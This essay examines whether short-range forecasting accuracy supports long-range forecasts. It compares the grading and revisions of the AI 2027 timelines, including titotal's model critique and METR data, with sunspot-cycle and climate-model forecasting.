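| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.33 |
| Gain on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 13 points | 2.5 points | 0.19 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly above 1 |
| Task length at 80% success, against the forecasting model | – | – | 1.04 |
| Task length at 80% success, against the published graph | – | – | 0.66 |

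The last two rows use the same measurements of AI systems. They differ because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and did not match the model behind it. Growth in task length was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which of the team's curves is taken as the prediction.

The average depends on how the team combines the measures. Grouping the predictions by subject and then averaging the groups gives 58 to 66 percent. Averaging all 15 predictions separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the grouped figure because they do not want one subject to dominate. That is a sensible reason, but the choice moves the implied dates by a year or so:

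new date = April 2025 + (time from April 2025 to the scenario's date) / pace

| Pace | Coding fully automated (January 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (end of 2027 in the scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, which moves their own estimate for the 65 percent case to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

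The formula applies one pace to the whole scenario, including the period when AI does most of the research. The team measured that pace in 2025, when people still did nearly all AI research. If AI speeds up research much less than the scenario assumes, the second column of dates could be far too early even if the first is right.

### Why the figure rose to 75 percent

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading that put the pace at about 75 percent. The analysis followed in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026), which gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged.

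The two gradings cover different predictions, so the rise from 65 to 75 percent does not simply mean that AI progress sped up. The team dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the second grading, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which has the lowest pace in the table above. It also dropped the late-2025 computing-power predictions.

The largest error was on public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey the team had chosen to measure it. A team member later suggested that they should perhaps have left this measure out, because public awareness does not affect how fast AI improves. The argument is reasonable, but an average becomes a weaker test if forecasters remove measures after seeing the results.

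The estimated speed-up of AI research also lagged behind the scenario, because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of that year was therefore close to what it had originally assumed for the start. This speed-up matters more to the scenario than any other quantity, and the team graded it by comparing two of its own estimates.

### titotal's criticism of the original model

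A separate forecasting model, built mainly by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, supported the scenario's dates. Its simpler version starts from METR's task length at 80 percent success, which was then about 15 minutes, and estimates when that length will reach the level needed for a "superhuman coder". Lifland set that level at 10 years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half. The two thresholds are 6.3 doublings apart, or about two years at a four-month doubling time.

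In about 40 percent of the simulations, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time needed for *n* doublings is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As *n* grows, this approaches 45 months without exceeding it. The task length therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. titotal reports that when a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds 36 doublings, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

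The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that this change is unfair to the model. If doubling becomes easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time, which would move the whole curve later. This answers the nanosecond example, but it also means the forecast depends on how far along the curve today's systems are, which a few years of data on short tasks can hardly show.

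The team's main argument for accelerating growth is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length, which only faster-than-exponential growth can reach by a finite date. The argument does not establish when the acceleration starts. Lifland's intuition is that it becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months, where planning and correcting mistakes matter more than specialised knowledge. Models in 2025 were far below that level, so their results could not test this claim.

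titotal showed how little the existing data constrained the forecast by fitting two curves with three parameters each. They were almost indistinguishable over METR's measurements, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. The AI Futures Project agreed with this point and wrote that the passage would have been at home on its own blog.

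Events have since ruled out the two fastest curves, one of which used the original model with Jurkovic's settings. Both predicted that AI would pass a month and a half of work in mid-2026, but in November 2026 the best models were reportedly at about a work week, and at a lower success rate. The other four curves range from a superhuman coder in 2027 to none at all, so 17 months of results left most of the disagreement unresolved.

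titotal also found plain errors. Run backwards, the model implied that AI research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools was 3 to 30 percent. The team traced this to a bug, and fixing it moved the median date nine months later. The more complex version of the model supposedly began with a curve fitted to scores on the RE-Bench benchmark, but the code used the forecasters' own guesses instead. After all the corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the simpler model's median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

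The team paid each critic $500 but rejected titotal's conclusion that people should not base decisions on such a model. It replied that people have to make decisions that depend on AI's future anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal would rather look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The team also recommends such plans, but thinks they have to cover the possibility that AGI comes soon.

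### How the dates moved

The team's milestones include the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. They also include the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date | Forecast | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 | – |
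| January 2026 | AGI: Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 | New model with less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo mid-2028 (was late 2029), Lifland mid-2030 (was early 2032) | Faster growth in task length; Kokotajlo also required a shorter task length |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
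| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up |

The forecast dates moved later more because of changes in modelling than because of events. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, compares the new model with the old one at Lifland's settings and finds that the superhuman coder arrives up to five years later, in December 2031. About two of those years come from a smaller effect of AI on research, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, one from including the computing power that experiments need, and one from changes to other settings. Only 0.6 years came from slower growth in task lengths than expected. Several newspapers compared the scenario's most likely year with the new model's median, and so reported a larger delay than the authors' own views showed.

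New evidence played a larger part in the April 2026 update. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's revised tasks and newly tested models had shown faster growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend, that judgement alone shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

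The August method follows the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. If AI makes them *u* times as fast, the method assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

This gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. METR's low estimate of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as something like a lower bound, would give spring 2030. The average of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported would give September 2027. Kokotajlo took some confidence from getting about the same date from this method, revenue and task length. But he chose the settings for all three, and the team acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices.

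The largest change came in November. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The AI Futures Project converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7

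*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put that five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, the measure closest to the scenario's central claim had gone from behind schedule to ahead of it. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

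The estimate behind this change is uncertain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, which would put AI's contribution between 1.1 and 2.5. METR also concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

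### Slower than the scenario, but earlier dates

Between February and August 2026, the team graded progress as slower than the scenario but moved its own forecast dates earlier. These results are compatible because the scenario was faster than the authors' median forecasts. In February, progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace implied full automation of coding in about mid-2028, after the adjustment for slower growth. Kokotajlo's median was then 2029, so progress could be slower than the scenario and still faster than he expected.

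The dates also depend on assumptions that early benchmark results barely test. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that replacing accelerating growth with exponential growth would move his forecast for an automated coder five years later, to 2034. A four-month doubling time would bring it back to 2030, even without acceleration. No benchmark score from 2025 could be used to determine which of these assumptions was right. The two authors saw the same results, yet their medians for AGI differed by three years in April 2025 and by four in January 2026.

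On one reading of this record, the team responded well to evidence. It published its forecasts with dates and reasons, paid people to find mistakes, and revised its forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo also stated beforehand what would change his mind. In December 2025 he thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, and wrote that he would expect AGI sooner if growth continued at the current rate. Growth continued, and he moved his forecast earlier.

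The record also fits a long-range claim that short-range results cannot refute. The team moved the date of AI's takeover of research later when progress was slow and earlier when it was fast, but kept the takeover in the forecast. The November evidence contradicted the team's model as well as its dates. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues could not explain why the model had been wrong. They kept its structure, selected the simulations that matched METR's estimate and obtained a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, though simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

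Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He argues that many people were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster progress, and that small changes in acceleration can move the dates a lot.

What happens by the end of 2027 may be only weak evidence of whose forecast was better. Suppose the team's forecast amounts to a 60 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives by then, and Mowshowitz's to a 40 percent chance. Either outcome would favour one forecast over the other by only 1.5 to 1. If companies or governments deliberately slow development, as the team has urged, the condition attached to its forecast will not hold and nobody will be able to score it.

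## When short-range accuracy supports a long-range forecast

A long-range forecast such as *AI 2027* may be hard to judge even after its date has passed, so people look at the forecaster's short-range record instead. That record supports the long-range forecast only under certain conditions.

### Four assumptions behind transfer

Transfer from short lead times to long ones rests on four assumptions:

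1. The forecaster beats a suitable baseline at short lead times.
2. The same causes govern the outcome at short and long lead times.
3. The short-range test is sensitive to the quantities that matter later.
4. Errors grow with lead time in a known way.

Some short-range records show little skill. Zhao and colleagues' neural network was probably no better one month ahead than a rule that needs no training, and individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat a forecast of no change. The McNish-Lincoln method, by contrast, clearly beats the mean cycle a year ahead. METR's trend easily beat a forecast of no change over 11 months, but that is a weak baseline.

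The causes of an outcome often change with lead time. A McNish-Lincoln forecast for a few months ahead depends mainly on the latest observation, while one for five years ahead depends mainly on the average of past cycles. NOAA's curve fit describes a cycle that is under way, but the next cycle grows out of a polar field that the curve leaves out. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over most of the research from people between the period that the authors have graded and the later period that matters.

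A short test can also fail to measure the quantity that the long-range forecast depends on. Two sunspot models with different decay rates, or two AI trends with different doubling times, can look almost the same in a short test but give very different long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed about the near future.

Growth in error is well measured only for the McNish-Lincoln method, where it levels off after about 40 months. For other methods it has to be guessed, and reliability can differ sharply even between neighbouring lead times. Palmer and Weisheimer (2018), in *A Simple Pedagogical Model Linking Initial-Value Reliability with Trustworthiness*, checked forecasts of dry weeks in Europe from 80 starting dates. The probabilities were well calibrated for days 4 to 11, but for days 12 to 18 and beyond they had almost no relation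 to how often dry weeks occurred. *A personal perspective on modelling the climate system* explains that a weather model's systematic errors are secondary a day or two ahead but central over a season. A model can therefore be accurate at short range despite having errors that will make its longer forecasts unreliable.

### Testing a method for a stated purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose rather than whether it is good in general. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) distinguishes two senses of "adequate". An adequate model either succeeds on one occasion or is very likely to succeed whenever certain users apply it in a certain way under certain conditions. The dynamo forecast of Cycle 24 was adequate in the first sense. One cycle could not show that it was adequate in the second, and the inaccurate forecast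 of Cycle 25 is evidence that it was not.

Forecasters who predict storm surges 48 hours ahead can test their model directly by checking a sample of its 48-hour forecasts. When a direct test isn't possible, forecasters have to test the model in other circumstances and judge how similar those are to the ones they want to predict. Parker's example is a model that simulates how radioactive material would spread from a local reactor. Success with other materials over simple terrain may only weakly support using the model where the terrain is complex. A 12-month test of a ten-year forecast is indirect in the same way.

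In 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz similarly warned, as Parker recounts, that impressive past performance does not guarantee future performance, and that a match with observations only partly supports a model. Parker adds that people who take such a match as confirming the whole model may trust its other results without good reason. For example, a sunspot method that predicts average drag over a mission well enough for one satellite operator may be useless to another who needs the date of the maximum.

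Climate scientists already apply this approach. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables. The approach is harder to apply when one group produces data and another uses them, as *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis 2026) argues from a case in microbiome research. Forecasters who rely on benchmarks designed by others may have the same difficulty.

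### Why failure and success count differently

How much a test result should change our confidence depends on how often good and poor methods would produce it:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if the long-range forecast is good) / (chance of the result if it is poor)

The last factor is called the likelihood ratio. The table assumes that a method's long-range forecast is equally likely to be good or poor before the test. The pass rates are invented.

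| Short-range test | Pass rate if good | Pass rate if poor | Chance it is good after a pass | Chance it is good after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, same mechanism | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Demanding, same mechanism | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Very hard, same mechanism | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| Unrelated mechanism | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the easy test, a pass multiplies the odds that a method is good by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, because most poor methods pass too. A failure divides the odds by four. Forecasting next month's smoothed sunspot number is an easy test of this kind. In the demanding test, good methods pass no more often than in the easy one, but a pass multiplies the odds by almost five because most poor methods fail. A short-range success supports a long-range forecast to the extent that methods with bad long-range forecasts would have failed the same test.

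The asymmetry does not hold for every test. If a test is so hard that even good methods usually fail it, passing is strong evidence for a method and failing is only weak evidence against it. If success depends on something unrelated to the long-range outcome, neither result is evidence about the long-range forecast. For example, the polar-field method does not predict individual months, but that is no evidence against its forecast of the maximum.

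Each pass of the easy test is weak evidence, but ten independent passes would multiply the odds by 5.6. Passes from the same solar cycle, or from AI models tested on the same tasks, are not independent, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. A forecaster's record may also depend partly on the period it covers. *Atmospheric seasonal forecasts of the twentieth century* finds that skill in predicting a major pattern of winter weather over the North Atlantic varied from decade to decade.

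### Seasonal forecasts as a check on climate projections

Climate science offers some of the best evidence that short-range accuracy can support long-range forecasts. Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008), in *Toward seamless prediction*, proposed using seasonal forecasts, which look a few months ahead, to correct projections of rainfall decades ahead. If a model's seasonal probabilities are badly calibrated in some region, its climate projections for that region may be unreliable too, because some of the same processes affect both.

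Suppose a "dry" season is one in the driest third of past seasons, so that its normal probability is one in three. Forecasters group past seasonal forecasts by the probability they gave and plot how often dry seasons followed. A slope of 1 means good calibration, and a slope of 0 means that the forecasts contain no information. In its simplest form, the correction shrinks the projected probability *p* towards one third by the slope *b*:

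corrected probability = 1/3 + *b*(*p* − 1/3)

With a slope of 0.5, a projected 60 percent chance of a dry season becomes 47 percent.

Palmer and colleagues applied their method to the models behind the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Palmer's *Towards the Seamless Prediction of Weather and Climate* finds that seasonal forecasts of dry winters in northern Europe are poorly calibrated, and recommends discounting the strong long-range probabilities there. The correction matters for decisions such as whether Britain needs a national water grid, a question that Weisheimer, Palmer and colleagues (2007) raise after two dry winters in southern England. They report in *Reliability of Climate-Change Projections of Precipitation* that the correction is particularly large over Europe.

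Palmer also gives an example in which six-hour forecasts bear on long-term warming. Some versions of a climate model warmed very strongly when clouds mixed only slowly with the air around them. In a weather model, cutting the mixing rate to a fifth unbalanced the heating and cooling in the first hours. This imbalance counts against the high-warming versions because the same cloud process operates over hours and over decades. It is also easier to detect in a short forecast than in a long simulation, because errors in different processes have had less time to cancel out. However, Palmer notes that the two results came from different models.

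Palmer and Weisheimer illustrate the argument with an imaginary machine and a flawed model of it. A ball dropped onto a ridge rolls down one of two channels, each leading to a cup. The machine's channels have a twist that the model lacks. Half the balls land in each cup in both versions, so the model's long-run averages are correct. But when a fan blows across the ridge, the left cup receives fewer balls in the machine and more in the model. Forecasts of single drops would have revealed the missing twist before anyone switched on the fan, because from some starting points the model predicts the wrong cup every time. They conclude that good calibration at short range is necessary, though not sufficient, for trusting a model's response to a new influence such as greenhouse gases.

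The example shows that a short test can find such a fault, but Palmer and Weisheimer built the machine to have one. Their paper also reports two objections. In a 2009 comment on the original proposal, Scaife, Buontempo and colleagues argued that seasonal forecasts only estimate the climate's natural variation and are therefore largely irrelevant to its long-term response. Stott and colleagues argued in 2016 that a model can correctly attribute an extreme event to climate change even if nobody could have predicted that event. Palmer and Weisheimer reply that calibration also tests whether a model gives the normal probability when nothing more can be known. This answers Stott and colleagues fairly well, but Palmer and Weisheimer need evidence that the same faults affect both seasonal and long-term forecasts to answer Scaife and colleagues.

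### A test with a stand-in for the future

In *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability*, Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016) tested whether a model's seasonal forecast reliability can be used to correct its long-range climate projections. To avoid waiting until 2100 for observations, they ran one atmospheric model on a fine grid of about 20 km and a coarse grid of about 180 km, and treated the fine version's output as the truth. They checked the coarse version's seasonal hindcasts for 1979 to 2003 against the fine version, then used the results to correct the coarse projection for 2075 to 2099. The correction reduced errors in the projected frequency of wet and dry seasons in all 21 land regions. The largest reduction was 34 percent, for dry summers around the Mediterranean.

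The result in all 21 regions is less impressive than it sounds, because the team chose the strength of correction that brought the projection closest to the "truth" for each region, season and type of event. They could also choose to apply no correction, so the error could not increase. For summers, the best strength was more than half of the full correction in most regions, which suggests that a forecaster without this hindsight would usually have reduced the error too. In the Mediterranean case, the full correction was best.

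Two other features weaken the support for transfer. The gains were not clearly related to how badly calibrated the seasonal forecasts had been, although the theory suggests that the worst-calibrated regions should gain most. The correction also always pulls probabilities towards one third, so applying the same pull in every region might have worked about as well, but the team did not test this. The team gave both versions the same sea temperatures, so the test covers fast processes such as clouds and convection but not slow changes in the ocean.

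### Slow processes that a short test misses

Christensen and Berner (2019), in *From reliable weather forecasts to skilful climate response*, worked out when a short-range test should be informative. If a small, constant influence *f* acts on a system, the average eventually changes by:

change in average = ∫₀^∞ *M*(τ) *f* dτ

Here *M*(τ) is the effect that remains a time τ after a small push. A forecast of length *L* tests *M* only up to *L*, while the long-term change depends on all of it. If the effect of a push fades exponentially with a timescale *T*, the share of the response that falls within the test is:

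share tested = 1 − e^(−*L*/*T*)

A three-month forecast covers nearly 100 percent of the decay of a process that fades over ten days and 2.5 percent of the decay of one that fades over ten years. Christensen and Berner therefore recommend testing forecasts at the timescale of the slowest important processes.

They also showed that short-range calibration can make a model's response to outside influences look better or worse than it is. They built three simplified models of a standard artificial weather system and made 40-member forecasts from 300 starting points. One model was well calibrated at short and long lead times but responded badly to an outside influence. Its forecasts had large errors but spread out quickly enough to cover them. Another was badly calibrated at both lead times but responded correctly to one of the two influences they tried. It represented the slow processes correctly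 but not the fast ones. Only the third model was well calibrated and also responded well.

The second model is a counterexample to Palmer and Weisheimer's claim that short-range calibration is necessary. A short-range failure counts against a long-range forecast only if its cause also affects the long-range outcome, and we cannot tell the cause from a poor score alone.

### Warming projections checked decades later

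Climate scientists can also check long-range forecasts directly, because some are now old enough. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, in most cases up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed rate of warming, four predicted too much warming, and three predicted too little.

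A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because its users assumed the wrong amounts of gas. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the change in "forcing", the extra energy that human activity traps in the climate system, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied response = 3.7 W/m² × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

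On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best known, the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, overestimated warming by about 54 percent. Its forcing grew 27 percent faster than the observed forcing, so the model's response to a given forcing was only about 21 percent too strong (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21).

Hausfather and colleagues found an average skill score of 0.69 relative to a forecast of no change. They calculated it from root-mean-square errors, so a score of 0.69 means the typical projection missed the warming trend by about 31 percent. With squared errors, as in the usual skill score, a miss of that size would score about 0.90. The table gives their scores for Hansen's scenario and for projections by Mitchell, by Rasool and Schneider, and by Manabe and Stouffer.

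| Projection | Period checked | Skill for warming | Skill for response to forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Manabe and Stouffer, 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Mitchell's temperature projection was almost perfect, partly because two errors cancelled out. Like several others from the 1970s, the model ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made its response too strong, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too weak. Even an accurate 30-year forecast can therefore be poor evidence about the next 30 years, because the errors may stop cancelling out. RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists, concluded from the study that models are right "for mostly the right reasons". The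 scores for response support this for most of the models, but not for Mitchell's.

A forecast of no change was an easy baseline to beat for the later projections, which were published when warming was already under way. It was a fairer baseline in the 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades and extending that trend would have been even less accurate. The 17 projections are far from independent, since they cover overlapping parts of a single warming trend and three of them come from the same Hansen model.

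Still, this is much stronger evidence for long-range forecasting than any record of seasonal forecasts. It does not show that short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. The early models could not predict the weather or next year's temperature, and trust in them was not based on a short-range record. They worked because the modelers had identified a cause that would dominate over several decades and had estimated its effect reasonably well.

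### When the distant forecast is easier

A forecast can have more skill at long lead times than at short ones if the outcome depends on a slow cause that short-term variation hides at first. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.02 degrees a year, and individual years scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. One forecaster knows the true trend and another assumes half of it. The baseline forecast is that the present average will continue.

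| Lead time | Skill with the true trend | Skill with half the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10 years | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30 years | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The first forecaster's typical error stays the same as lead time increases, but the baseline's error grows. After one year, neither forecaster has much skill and the test barely distinguishes them. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis for this reason. Ten years of observations were too few to draw many useful conclusions.

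Tetlock's nuclear experts showed a similar pattern: they did little better than the baseline at five years but had half its error at 25 years. Slow causes also explain much of the skill in seasonal forecasts. In *A multiple model assessment of seasonal climate forecast skill for applications*, Lavers, Luo and Wood (2009) note that these forecasts rely on sea temperatures, which change slowly enough to influence the weather for months. The researchers found significant skill at long lead times only in the equatorial Pacific.

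Looking further ahead or averaging over more years does not improve a forecast if the model misrepresents the slow cause. The climate scientist Shepherd writes that nearly everything we can say with confidence about climate change concerns global patterns of surface temperature, which depend mainly on the balance of heat. Regional rainfall depends much more on how the atmosphere circulates, and models disagree widely about it even a century ahead.

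## Where the comparison between the Sun and AI fails

Forecasts don't change the physics behind the solar cycle, while AI progress depends on companies, governments and, increasingly, AI systems. Most of the resulting differences make a short record a weaker guide to AI's long-range future than to the Sun's, but a few help AI forecasters.

### Repeated cases

Solar physicists can test a method against records of 24 complete numbered cycles, and a method that works only by luck will usually fail on some of them. AI forecasters have no completed case of AI taking over AI research to test their methods against. Older AI forecasts offer little help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

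Forecasters can partly compensate for this by using data from other technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They assumed that every technology follows the same kind of random process, in which the logarithm of its cost falls by a steady amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. They made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data, and found that errors grew with lead time much as their model predicted.

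Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies partly with hindsight. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting at the time could not have known which ones to drop. None of the remaining 53 technologies carried out research to improve itself, so we can infer little from their record about what happens if AI does.

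### How errors grow

The error of a sunspot forecast levels off because solar activity stays within a limited range. An exponential trend has no such limit. In the simplest version of Farmer and Lafond's model, the error in the logarithm of the cost after *τ* years is:

mean squared error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The *τ* term comes from accumulated shocks. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in estimating the trend, and it becomes the larger term once the lead time *τ* exceeds the length of the record.

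For transistors, *K* is 0.24. With ten years of data, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.3 after one year, 1.9 after five and 6.4 after 20. Squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice what the formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs.

The same errors look less serious when the forecast is for a date. Transistor costs fell by about 40 percent a year, so an error of a factor of 6.4 after 20 years means getting the date wrong by less than four years. Since most arguments about AI are about dates, compounding matters less than it first seems to. However, Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and METR's task-length horizon has grown faster than any of their technologies improved.

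Benchmarks with a maximum score behave more like the sunspot number. When the best models already score 90 percent, any forecast between 90 and 100 percent for next year's best score will be off by at most 10 points, so a small error is weak evidence of skill.

### The shape of the curve

A few years into a solar cycle, forecasters can fit a standard curve, and they know that the rise will soon end. AI progress has no standard curve, and its growth rate has changed without much warning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and it dates the change to April 2024.

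A larger break came in 2026, when pretraining loss began to fall faster. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and broadest stage of its training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Over nine months, it would fall by 0.017 at the old rate and 0.117 at the new one.

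The new trend covers less than a year and was measured on text from OpenAI's own code, so other text might show a different pattern. Still, more than three years of slow decline did not reveal that the rate was about to rise sevenfold. The next break could just as well be a slowdown. Unlike a solar forecaster in the middle of a cycle, an AI forecaster does not know whether growth will level off in one year or in 20.

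### What the numbers measure

SIDC changed the scale of the sunspot number in 2015, but observers still count sunspots, and forecasters can convert old values to new ones. AI researchers replace benchmarks with different tests once the benchmarks stop distinguishing between models. On the exam questions of MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, close to the 90 percent that human experts score. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test hardly distinguishes them, and researchers have no conversion factor between MMLU scores and scores on a harder test.

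Developers can also influence the measurement. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Meta entered a public ranking with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversational style and that differed substantially from the one it released.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic problem. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI ability has equal steps. Whether progress is speeding up therefore depends on the measure. Scores of 10, 20 and 40 in successive years show accelerating growth, but their logarithms rise by equal steps. This objection matters less for forecasts of a specific event, such as a model first completing a month-long project, because the date does not depend on the measure.

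Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems, because a company can calculate it for every model on the same unseen text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so tracking only the loss would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

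### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

People who build, fund and regulate AI read forecasts about it and may act on them. The clearest precedent is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The computer industry came to use it as a baseline for planning. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. In this case, the reaction made the forecast more accurate.

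*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that predictions of AGI have a similar effect, because they help justify continued investment and shape policy. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much investment any forecast produced. Companies that expect to profit from AI would have invested a great deal anyway.

Forecasts about AI can quickly affect share prices. In February 2026 a small firm, Citrini Research, published a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which AI has pushed US unemployment to 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen by 38 percent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the memo may have partly caused that week's market dip. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, which pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11 percent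 in a year (Lichtenberg, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026). The episode is not evidence that the forecast changed the pace of AI research.

Other forecasters want to prevent what they predict. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said their goal in *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy", but they also hoped to start a discussion about how to steer towards a better future. Several of them have since published a plan for doing so, *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues), which describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), by one of the same forecasters, calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible. If they persuade governments, their original forecast may turn out wrong because people believed it.

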